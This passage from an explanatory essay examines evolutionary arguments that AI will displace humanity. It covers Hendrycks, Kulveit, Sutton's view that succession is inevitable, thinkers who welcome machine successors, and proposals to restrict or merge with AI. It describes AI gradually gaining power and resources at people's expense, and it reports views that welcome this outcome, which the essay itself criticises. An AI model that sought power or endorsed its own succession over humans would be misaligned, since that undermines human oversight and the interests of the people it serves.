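Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour AI over people by default, but he thinks people could prevent machines from replacing them. He writes that it is possible to "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", and cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He also cites aviation, where airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, but under strict safety rules, so competition rewarded companies for building safe aircraft. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years.

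AI is harder to regulate than nerve gas or aviation. Restricting AI might slow a country's economic growth, whereas giving up nerve gas doesn't. People might also not notice a gradual loss of influence the way they notice a plane crash, especially while they were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people have more incentive to get round a restriction the more value it sacrifices, so they expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing its revenues, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

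These difficulties are political. Natural selection has no foresight, but people can see that a competition is harming them and change its rules. They sometimes fail to do so, and the theory of evolution does not determine whether they will fail this time.

### Expecting succession and welcoming it

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no authority can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. His prediction is easier to fulfil because he counts augmented humans, as well as machines, as successors.

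Sutton's reasoning hardly depends on biology, so the objection that evolution has no direction does not weaken it. His weakest claim is that intelligence leads to power. Scientists don't generally rule politicians, and an intelligent machine has only the resources that people give it or it can take. He is right that humanity has no single government, but countries have still agreed to limit dangerous weapons.

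He also encouraged people to view the change positively, and suggested that they could choose to regard intelligent machines as their offspring. Moravec takes a similar attitude in *Mind Children*. But predicting the change doesn't justify approving of it, just as most people still see doctors even though they accept that they will die.

Others have been enthusiastic too. In an account by the physicist Max Tegmark that Hendrycks quotes, Google co-founder Larry Page regarded digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has found beauty in being a small part of a process that leads the universe towards higher complexity. Daniel Faggella, who held a gathering on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", but only one that meets certain conditions, including consciousness. His position is easier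 to defend than Schmidhuber's, because even a cancer can be complex, so complexity isn't obviously good.

Hendrycks finds such views deeply alarming and replies that evolution is often bad for the creatures it produces. Animals put enormous effort into claws, shells and poisons, and many end up no better off than their ancestors because their enemies have evolved as well. Machines in open competition might get stuck in the same sort of conflict. He argues that even someone who cares only about a future civilisation spread across the universe has little reason to hurry, because a mistake could destroy that entire future, while each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach.

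The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote the *Reply to Boudry*, has warned that if people fail to act, AI that can evolve will "replace or at least dominate humans". In the same statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he and his colleagues asked for human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support. Someone can sign that statement while believing that machines would win an unrestricted competition, and many opponents of superintelligence support restrictions because they believe this.

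Estep accepts that the transfer of power is under way, but wants people to keep merging with AI as insurance against both extinction and irrelevance. This revives the hope of Butler's essay on limbs. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Something similar happened when two microbes fused to form the first complex cells. The descendants of one microbe survive in almost every animal and plant as mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.
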